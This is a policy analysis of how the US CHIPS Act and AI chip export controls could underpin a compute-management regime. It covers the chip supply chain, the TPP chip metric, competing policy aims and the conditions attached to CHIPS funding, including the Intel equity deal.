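# Building a compute-management regime for powerful AI on the US CHIPS Act and chip export controls

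## The chip supply chain, the CHIPS Act and export controls

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, runs on large numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States and funds chip research. US export controls restrict which foreign buyers can get American technology, and since October 2022 they have covered the best AI chips. Both laws already apply to many of the companies that make and sell AI chips. Although Congress wrote neither to track computing power, they are the obvious starting point for a government that wants to know where large amounts of AI computing power are and who uses them.

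### Why AI depends on compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. To train a model, a developer repeatedly feeds it data, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to bring the two closer. The usual measure of training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, each of which counts as one FLOP. Running the trained model also takes compute because each answer requires new calculations with the model's internal numbers. A popular model therefore keeps using chips long after its training ends.

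The research organization Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips, mostly from company disclosures and analysts' reports. It put their combined computing power at the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 data center chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026). The stock needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

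An AI chip is an expensive physical object that few parties handle before it reaches a data center, whereas anyone can copy data and code in seconds.

### From design to data center

The H100 starts as a design at Nvidia, a US company. The other large designers, AMD and Broadcom, are also American. Broadcom works with data center operators such as Google on the operators' own chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that one firm holds 86 percent of the market for AI accelerators (chips for AI work). Three firms hold 74 percent of the market for chip design software.

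Nvidia then sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC of Taiwan makes the H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. Samsung is a smaller alternative. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's annual report lists both companies as its foundries. The machines that print the finest patterns on these chips use extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

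A fast processor also needs fast memory, or it sits idle waiting for data. The H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Its three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. A separate step, advanced packaging, joins the memory stacks and the processor into one unit. TSMC does about 90 percent of this packaging, using a process called CoWoS. *Artificial Intelligence* scores each step in the supply chain on a concentration index, where 10,000 means a single supplier. Design software scores 2,030, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, packaging 8,100 and ASML's machines 10,000.

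After packaging, the supply chain widens. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, combine the chips with thousands of cheaper parts to make servers and racks. They work in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centers, including Mexico. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes this segment as much harder to trace than the rest.

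Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It ranks Google first because of the chips Google designs for itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. Even a complete register of owners would therefore omit many of the companies that matter most to a compute-management regime.

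Several proposals for international AI agreements depend on this supply chain being narrow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabrication plants that AI chip production needs, and infers that monitoring the supply is comparatively easy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start with HBM production, chip fabrication and the steps after them, along with ASML's machines. It concedes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. This is a problem because monitors have no easy way into Chinese plants. A second problem, for a regime based on American law, is that the tightest bottlenecks are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Washington has direct authority over the chip designers, but for the rest of the chain it needs either the help of foreign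 governments or rules that apply outside the US.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on August 9, 2022. Congress wanted to bring chip factories ("fabs") back to the United States, whose share of the world's fabrication capacity had fallen from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The act appropriated $50 billion for a CHIPS for America Fund, including $39 billion for companies that build or expand fabs in the country. The Department of Commerce runs the program through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By the end of January 2025, the department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of the companies. It negotiated terms with each company separately. About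 59 percent of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips. The act also pays for research, including a program on advanced packaging, and sets aside $2 billion for defense work, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Chipmakers that begin construction before December 31, 2026, can also claim a tax credit, originally 25 percent of their capital costs and now 35 percent. The $39 billion program received its last appropriation in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September.

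### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad power to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Earlier statutes kept lapsing, and presidents ran the system almost entirely on emergency powers for nearly 24 years, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). The 2018 act has no expiration date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out by writing and enforcing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

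A license is BIS's permission for a particular seller to send particular items to a particular buyer for a particular use. Most goods don't need one. When the EAR require a license, the seller applies, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application along with Commerce. A reviewing agency has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, BIS treats it as having no objection. Disputes can go as far as the president. For many items, BIS announces in advance that it will review applications with a presumption of approval or of denial. It also writes license exceptions, which let a seller ship without applying if the sale meets set conditions. A criminal violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

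The requirement can attach in several ways. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by a Washington think tank, distinguishes four:

- List-based controls cover the items on BIS's Commerce Control List.
- End-user controls cover particular buyers, chiefly the companies and institutions on BIS's Entity List.
- End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item, even one that is not on the list.
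- Services controls cover what American people and firms do to support certain activities abroad, even when no American goods change hands.

American rules also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if the equipment used to make it is. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to any firm that used US tools to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chips, and it defined "US-origin" so broadly that, on CSIS's reading, effectively every chip in the world qualifies. No allied country has a meaningful equivalent. Even with this legal reach, the United States needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a warehouse abroad.

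BIS applied these powers to AI chips on October 7, 2022. It added advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment to the control list for China, and imposed end-use controls on supercomputers and advanced chip production there. From then on, Nvidia needed a license to export its A100 and H100 chips to China. It responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The slower link put the chips outside the rule with little loss of capability. BIS later found that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s.

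The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fixed this in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new test for a chip used processing power alone, regardless of link speed. BIS also broadened the license requirement, which now covered Macau, the arms-embargoed countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5 (China, Russia, Iran and 19 others; "restricted countries" from here on), and further countries through which chips might be diverted. BIS presumed denial for restricted countries. For the others it presumed approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a restricted country. Nvidia announced three more chips for China the next month.

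### Measuring chips and training runs

The 2023 test uses a measure with the name total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so data-sheet speeds usually include the doubling already. Bit length is how many bits each number takes up. Chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds in the two formats comparable. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

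For the H100, the University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second "with sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros. BIS counts speed without sparsity, which is half as much, or 1,979 trillion:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying the 16-bit speed, about 989 trillion, by 16 gives almost the same result. (The data sheet also lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion with sparsity, but using that figure doubles the TPP.) BIS controls any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. The National Law Review gives higher TPPs for newer Nvidia chips, about 36,000 for the B200 and 54,000 for the B300.

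Buyers can get around a limit on single chips by combining several smaller ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, for example, add up to 4,800. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more, which means its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. For groups of chips, regulators add up the individual scores to get an aggregate TPP. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to foreign data centers sets its threshold in aggregate TPP.

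TPP is a rate, and a training run is a total. To get from chips to FLOP:

training compute = number of chips × 989 trillion × 0.4 × seconds

The 989 trillion is the H100's peak 16-bit speed. The 0.4 is a round guess at the share of that speed a large training run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30 percent utilization, every result would be a quarter lower. One H100 running for a day (86,400 seconds) yields about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the other results follow by multiplying that figure.

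| H100 chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total compute by training for longer. With 10,000 H100s, for example, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in a little under ten months. A cap on cluster size therefore slows a training run but does not by itself limit the run's total compute.

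### What a compute-management regime has to settle

A compute-management regime is a set of rules and institutions that record where large amounts of AI compute are, who uses them, and which uses need permission. *How to Catch a GPU* sketches a strict version for an international agreement, which would track every new AI chip in scope from fabrication to installation in a controlled facility and apply a presumption of denial to any transfer outside the regime. Current US law falls far short of this. CHIPS Act funding gives the government leverage over companies that build factories in the United States, but export controls apply when chips leave the country, so a chip that a US seller ships to a data center in Texas needs no export license.

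Anyone who wants to build a regime out of these parts has nine decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Aim: which dangers the regime should reduce, and whose.
2. Conditions on funding: what a chipmaker owes the government in return for a subsidy.
3. Production: whose designs a foundry may manufacture.
4. Export: which countries and companies may have finished chips, and how many.
5. Use: who may rent computing power from a data center, and for what.
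6. Tracking: how the government learns where a chip is after its sale.
7. Enforcement: who looks for smuggled chips, and with what staff and penalties.
8. Domestic reach: whether AI developers inside the United States must report or ask permission too.
9. Test of success: what result would show that the regime works, or that it has failed.

The government mainly needs to know about buyers abroad to keep chips away from a foreign military. Export law does not supply the records from American data centers that the government would need to spot a dangerous training run in Texas.

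## What a compute-management regime is meant to achieve

People who want the United States to manage AI compute disagree about the purpose. Some want to keep frontier computing power away from China. Others want the rest of the world to build on American chips and cloud services. Officials designed the diffusion framework, the January 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports, to keep the largest clusters of chips in the United States and allied countries, under security standards. A group of researchers wants to reduce the danger from powerful AI no matter who builds it. All of them would use much the same tools but set very different rules.

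### Denying China frontier compute

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the Senate Banking Committee to deny China advanced chips. He said China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but too few good chips, which makes compute "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race". He fears that Beijing would use more compute to wage warfare precise enough to target individuals and to build a surveillance state that can track and coerce each citizen, a system it could sell to other governments. He puts advanced chips in the same class as rockets, which he said the United States would not have sold to the Soviet Union. He would also restrict sales of chipmaking machines, because they would eventually let China make its own chips.

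In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic predicted AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, perhaps as early as late 2026. It expected the first nation to build them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that is right, a delay of even two or three years is very valuable, though it is worth much less if the benefits of AI arrive gradually and leaders can't lock them in.

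Anthropic's confidence in chip controls is based on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, training data and training compute. Anthropic also points out that a fixed limit on chips becomes stricter over time, because the chips China may buy stay the same while American ones improve. By 2027, a developer with only export-compliant chips could therefore face training costs ten times higher. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because its models compete with DeepSeek's. However, it also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who has no such interest, naming the chip embargo as his main constraint.

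### Spreading American technology

Chip sellers worry instead that customers whom Washington turns away will buy elsewhere and not come back. Nvidia and AMD argued that the diffusion framework could push countries toward Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the framework had signaled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI.

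*Export Controls on AI Chips*, published in January 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest version of the argument. If the US government capped a friendly country such as Singapore at half the chips it could use, a foreign supplier would fill the gap, gain a foothold for later sales and collect revenue that an American company would have spent on its next generation of chips. The foreign chips needn't be as good, because buyers can install more of them. And most buyers want the chips for lawful purposes.

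This argument holds only if a rival has enough chips to export. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, which would leave it little to export. ITIF's worry is more convincing for the 2030s than for the year in which ITIF raised it.

The Trump administration has tried both to sell American AI abroad and to restrict it. When it dropped the diffusion framework in May 2025, Commerce Undersecretary Jeffery Kessler promised to share the technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. Later that year, the administration approved sales of two Nvidia chips to China, the H20 and the more powerful H200. Feith shares the goal of American dominance in world markets but would exclude China when measuring it. He argues that chips sold there help Chinese companies train better models and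 build cloud services, which they then sell to third countries in competition with American ones. He thinks a high market share for Nvidia in China could be a sign of failure.

### Keeping the largest clusters under American and allied control

The Biden administration also wanted the world to use American technology, but on conditions. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet on the diffusion framework, said the United States had to avoid moving AI offshore and make sure that AI everywhere ran "on American rails". Companies from close allies could expand quickly abroad if they met security standards, within limits intended to keep "frontier training at home". BIS described the goal as "secure ecosystems" for AI.

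Theft is the best reason to care about location. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. Thieves can therefore get what the chip controls were supposed to protect by copying weights from a poorly guarded data center. To prevent this, the framework set security standards for storing the weights of advanced models that their developers keep private. It left developers free to publish weights.

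Another argument is economic. Anthropic compared AI data centers with solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which American companies first brought to market and Chinese companies now dominate. Once an industry has moved abroad, its former home government has little say over how it operates. Foreign governments can make the same argument about depending on the United States, and several are building their own AI infrastructure.

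### Reducing the danger from powerful AI, whoever builds it

A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether its developer trained it in Shanghai or Texas. Researchers who focus on this danger see export controls as only a partial solution, because most frontier developers are American. Feith, by contrast, told the Senate that strict export controls are fully compatible with light regulation at home.

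Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out what a government could do with compute if safety were the goal. They describe three capacities:

- **Visibility** means knowing who is training and running large models. A government could, for example, require cloud companies to report very large training runs.
- **Allocation** means steering compute toward some projects and away from others, for instance by subsidizing medical research or defenses against misuse.
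- **Enforcement** means stopping a developer who breaks the rules. In the most drastic version, several parties would each hold part of a cryptographic key, and a risky training run could not start until enough of them agreed.

The paper explored these mechanisms without endorsing all of them. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would bind. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion about this "healthy".

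### Why compute is a usable lever

Sastry and colleagues' general case for governing compute does not depend on the safety aim, and supporters of chip denial rely on much of it. AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. The paper identifies four properties that make compute the easiest of these to govern.

Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting the cooling, and needs a large building, a power connection and permits. It is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Code cannot be controlled this way, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and multiply by their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for a researcher's talent. Finally, the narrow supply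 chain lets a government apply rules at a handful of points.

An owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and even one in plain view reveals little about the models inside it. Operators know how many chips a customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. Serving a model to the public requires constant traffic, while training mostly uses data stored on site, so these records can help tell the two apart without anyone reading the customer's files, but they can't show whether a model in training will be dangerous.

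### Is compute a good measure of danger?

ITIF calls compute "a poor measure of AI model risk", because a small, well-designed model can be more dangerous than a large one. Sastry and colleagues give some of the best evidence for this objection. AlphaFold 2 outperformed humans at predicting the structure of proteins, though its training took under 10^23 FLOP, around a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Other researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Running a few copies of a trained model takes so little hardware that no chip regime could reliably control it.

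Compute is usually expected only to identify models for closer inspection. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes it as a proxy for deciding which systems need extra tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used compute this way by requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequence data.

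Almost no one can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues put the rental cost at $100 million or more, and their own inputs (H100s at $5.60 an hour, running at 30 percent of peak speed) give roughly $520 million. A threshold at that level would cover few harmless projects. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower and would cover many more.

ITIF would rather judge models by their performance, but nobody can do that until a model exists, and a regulator can count the chips before training starts. ITIF's own alternative to the country caps, controlling frontier clusters of 100,000 to 400,000 chips, was still a compute threshold, though a much higher one.

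Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Whether this makes a compute regime ineffective depends on what the regime is meant to control. If the concern is the most capable model of the day, compute remains a good guide as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. If the concern is a fixed capability, such as designing a pathogen, the compute needed will eventually fall below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research. A compute regime can delay that kind of danger, but other measures will be needed afterward.

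The power to grant or withhold compute is itself open to abuse. Officials could use it against critics, large companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors, and a central register of data centers would attract spies. Sastry and colleagues would therefore leave consumer and small-scale computing alone, collect as little private information as possible, and subject the regulator to judicial review and other checks. They would also update the thresholds regularly and reserve preventive controls for harms too large to compensate afterward.

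### Controls in layers

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, disputes the assumption that chips will remain a chokepoint. It argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers increasingly improve models without adding computing power, and that countries gain as much from using AI as from building the best model. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model at low cost despite the controls.

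It proposes controls at three layers. Thresholds on compute would limit who can train powerful models. Cloud companies would verify who gets access to frontier systems. Rules at the point of use would restrict who can query a model, which queries they can run and on what scale. An adversary might get around one layer but would find it much harder to get around all three. Chatham House insists that allies adopt the controls together, since otherwise users will move to whichever country has a gap in its rules.

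Chatham House's proposal still relies heavily on compute controls, because training thresholds and cloud checks both depend on knowing who has large numbers of chips. Its main addition is controls on queries, which work only when a company runs the model on its own servers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run its models and ask them anything. Query controls would therefore miss DeepSeek's models, which are Chatham House's main example, but they could be very effective against an adversary who rents an American company's model.

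### How the aim changes the design

The table shows what a regime might look like if it served each aim alone. The thresholds come from actual rules and proposals.

| Aim | Who is covered | Threshold | What companies report | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny China frontier compute | Companies based in restricted countries, and anyone who supplies them | 12 million aggregate TPP, about 750 H100s | Who owns and controls each customer | China's developers fall further behind in compute |
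| Spread American technology | Only the largest clusters and hostile users | 100,000 chips or more in one cluster | As little as possible | A high American share of the world's AI market |
| Keep the largest clusters in the US and allied countries | Buyers in most other countries | About 1,700 advanced chips per order and 50,000 per country | Security measures and the location of chips | Frontier training stays in trusted places and nobody steals the weights |
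| Reduce the danger from powerful AI | Every frontier developer, including American ones | 10^26 FLOP per training run, or 10^23 for biological models | Large training runs and safety test results | Nobody trains or releases a dangerous model unchecked |

The denial threshold comes from BIS's November 2026 remote access rule, as the National Law Review describes it, and applies to the computing power that a foreign data center offers a company from a restricted country. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A regime built to deny China compute therefore covers clusters that a regime built for safety would leave out. A 10^26 FLOP training run in Texas, by contrast, matters a great deal for safety but is irrelevant to denial.

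The sharpest conflict is between denying China advanced chips and selling them abroad, because every additional foreign buyer is a possible route to China. The remote access rule requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ITIF wants American companies to win growing markets like these. The government was divided over whether to issue the rule, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale.

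Heim and colleagues suggest a technical way to soften this conflict. Manufacturers could sell chips that form fast connections with only a small number of other chips, which would make them useful for ordinary work but poorly suited to frontier training. Nobody made such chips at the time of the proposal, and buyers could still use them to run trained models.

Keeping the largest clusters in trusted countries reduces goodwill among the countries left out. The European Commission complained that the diffusion framework would downgrade dozens of countries "to second-tier status". Chatham House advises middle powers to be wary of relying on AI systems they don't control, citing Washington's unpredictability.

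Denying China chips can also undermine safety. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting China off strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable controls to provoke it. His examples show that Beijing would pursue its own chips anyway, but the controls may still add urgency. If China succeeds, the United States loses its leverage over Chinese training runs, including those that endanger everyone. Anthropic's argument about being first adds to the problem by giving American developers a reason to hurry.

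Records of who uses the largest clusters would serve nearly all of these purposes. They could reveal a Chinese customer using a shell company, a data center with weak security or an unreported training run. ITIF objects to the burden of tracking every sale in every country, but its plan to control frontier clusters would require the government to know where they are.

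## Using CHIPS Act money to set conditions on chipmakers

A company that takes a federal grant signs a contract, and the government can use that contract to require things that no regulation does. The Commerce Department could, for example, pay a foundry to build in Arizona on condition that it reports how many AI chips it makes there and for which designers. Export law produces few such records when the foundry's customer is American. CHIPS Act contracts already restrict what recipients may do in China, so there is a precedent. But by late 2026 Commerce had promised most of the money for factories, and it had given up much of its leverage over Intel in exchange for shares.

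### Where the money stands

Of the $39 billion for factories, $3.5 billion goes to a separate program to supply secure chips to the military and intelligence agencies. *Semiconductors* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that by mid-July Commerce had promised 24 companies about $31.7 billion in grants from the other $35.5 billion and had awarded three companies $6.8 billion in loans.

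Commerce pays most grants in installments, as companies reach milestones such as installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. By April 2026 it had paid out $13.1 billion, including $7.9 billion to Intel. The other recipients had received only about 22 percent of what they were promised, so Commerce still held about $18 billion of their grants.

Little of the money not yet promised is likely to reach AI chipmakers. Commerce stopped taking applications for chip factories in June 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The factory program's remaining open call is for producers of materials and manufacturing equipment, as Mondaq's *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities* explains. The five newest recipients include a rare-earth mining company, a metal refinery and a magnet maker.

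The act gave Commerce $11 billion for research and required it to create a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would share expensive equipment. Commerce awarded $7.4 billion to a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the center. Natcast signed up 200 member organizations and began setting up three facilities. In August 2025, Commerce told Natcast in a letter that its creation had violated federal law and the agreement was therefore void. Natcast laid off its entire staff the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had been spent on leases and other shutdown costs.

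In April 2026 Commerce published a charter under which it would run the center itself. A month later, officials told GAO that they had not yet contacted the Departments of Defense and Energy or the National Science Foundation, which are all supposed to take part. Including other cancellations, Commerce had withdrawn $7.8 billion in research awards and spent about $507 million. It has since announced new awards and letters of intent worth about $4.2 billion, which leaves roughly $6 billion for further research, before subtracting the cost of the government's own continuing projects.

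The tax credit is the largest part of the act. Its 35 percent rate applies to property that enters service after 2025, and companies can take the credit as a cash payment. To qualify, a company must begin construction by December 31. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company can do this by starting significant physical work, such as pouring a foundation, or by incurring at least 5 percent of the cost. Permits, designs and site clearing don't count. Either way, the company must keep the project moving. The Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* says that a factory begun in 2026 could enter service up to ten years later and still qualify. Cato, a libertarian think tank that wants the credit to expire, uses official estimates to put its cost at more than $70 billion. It also cites an outside estimate of $205.6 billion, which it considers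 too high.

On November 19, Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years, according to 박 (2026) in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) says the extension could pass as part of the government funding bill due by December 11, but that Democrats may prefer to wait until they control Congress in January.

### The conditions already attached

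Congress worried that chipmakers would take American subsidies and then expand in China, so it attached two main conditions to the money, usually called guardrails. The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) defines them in detail. They cover four "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The first condition is the expansion clawback. For ten years after the award, a recipient may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. Congress made exceptions for existing factories that produce older kinds of chips, and for new factories that produce such chips mainly for the local market. The recipient must notify the Department of Commerce before any significant expansion, even if it believes an exception applies. Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding; Revised Definition* made clear that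 building a new factory also counts as an expansion.

Under the technology clawback, a recipient may not knowingly do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to one, in fields that Commerce has identified as sensitive. The term covers any company that a country of concern owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Research already under way can continue. Breaking either condition can cost a company its entire award. Commerce can also demand repayment if a parent or sister company does research that the recipient itself may not do.

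One commenter on the draft rule warned that China could easily create small research companies that would be hard to trace. Commerce answered that it expected recipients to exercise "appropriate diligence", which leaves recipients to do most of the investigating.

Commerce's guardrails exempt work on technical standards, customer support and some packaging. They also exempt the exchange of drawings and designs for products that one company buys from another, because chip designers have to share their designs with foundries. The guardrails therefore govern where a company builds factories and whom it does research with, but they don't stop a foundry from making AI chips for a Chinese designer, which is left to export controls. Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) describes the guardrails as broader than export controls overall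 and advises companies that they must comply with both.

The tax credit has a similar condition. According to Instead (2026), a tax-software company, the government can recapture the credit if the recipient makes certain transactions within ten years.

A compute-management regime could borrow much from these clauses, which cover conduct outside the United States, require advance notice, extend to related companies and carry a heavy penalty.

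### What the Intel deal gave the government

Intel signed its factory contract in November 2024. By the following August, Commerce still owed it $5.7 billion under that contract, and another $3.2 billion was due from the military program. The Trump administration agreed to release the whole $8.9 billion in return for shares. Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million of them at $20.47 each, for a 9.9 percent stake. GAO calculated that the shares were worth about $44.6 billion by mid-July 2026, which is about five times the purchase price.

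The government's 10 percent stake in Intel gives it little control. It gets no board seat and has agreed to vote with the board, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025). Its main special right is an option to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's share of its foundry business falls below 51 percent. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale of that business. Intel also warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could void the deal.

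In exchange, Commerce gave up its milestones. The amended contract treats Intel's six projects as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce declared all six complete on the day of the amendment and stopped requiring progress reports on the old milestones. Commerce gave up the power to withhold $5.7 billion if Intel missed its targets, and now owns shares that it has promised to vote as the board wishes. Taxpayers may be happy with the exchange, but it is a poor model for a government that wants to know what a foundry makes and for whom.

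The Commerce Department has nevertheless made shares a regular part of new awards. For example, USA Rare Earth gave the department shares worth $277 million in return for a grant of the same size. In four research awards announced in October 2026, the shares will carry no voting rights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*.

### How much pressure the money can exert

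A chipmaker will accept a condition if the condition costs it less than the subsidy is worth. Intel's numbers show how far that goes. When Commerce finalized the award, Intel planned to invest more than $100 billion in the United States, according to Evertiq's *US finalises $7.86 billion CHIPS Act funding for Intel*. Taking $100 billion as the total, and assuming that all of it qualifies for the tax credit:

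| Subsidy | Value | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $7.865 billion | 7.9% |
| Tax credit at 25% | $25 billion | 25% |
| Tax credit at 35% | $35 billion | 35% |

Even if a reporting requirement cost Intel as much as $1 billion over the life of these projects, Intel would still come out almost $7 billion ahead by taking the grant. If a stricter condition drove away customers and cost Intel $10 billion, it would do better to refuse the grant. But Congress could attach that same condition to the tax credit, and Intel would still have reason to claim the credit.

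Cato found that Intel recorded $5.4 billion in tax credits in 2025, seven times what it recorded in CHIPS grants.

TSMC's grant gives Commerce less leverage because the award fell below 4 percent of the company's planned American investment when TSMC raised that investment in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators that "4% or less" was the right share. A smaller share buys more factory per federal dollar, but it also makes the grant easier to turn down. Samsung's award, at 12.8 percent of its planned investment, gives the government more leverage. For TSMC, too, the tax credit is worth more than the grant. Cato cites a January 2025 estimate of $16.25 billion for its Arizona site, made when the credit's rate was still 25 percent.

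Cato argues that most of this money subsidizes factories that companies would have built anyway. It cites an analysis which found that, of the grant money that could be matched to projects, 65 percent went to projects announced before the act became law. If Cato is right, that is a reason to attach conditions, because a company that would have built anyway can absorb the cost of compliance and still profit, while one that needs its whole subsidy to make a factory profitable cannot.

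### Conditions a compute regime could add

Few published proposals would tie CHIPS money to AI governance. The Congressional Research Service's options for Congress concern faster reviews, the workforce and the supply of older chips. GAO's recommendations concern the missing research center, the packaging program and a lapsed advisory committee. Chipmakers mainly want the tax credit to continue. The case for new conditions therefore has to rest on what the existing contracts show is possible.

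**Production reporting** would be the simplest condition to add. Commerce already ties some payments to minimum production levels, so companies have to give it some output figures. A new contract could also require a count of AI chips by designer and total processing performance. The act does not mention such a count, but it tells Commerce to favor projects that serve national security, and recipients already have to sign an agreement. Even a rule limited to American factories would cover some of the most important chips, since TSMC's Arizona plant makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. The rule would cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan only if the contract included related companies, as the technology clawback does. TSMC would probably object, because its customers' orders are trade secrets.

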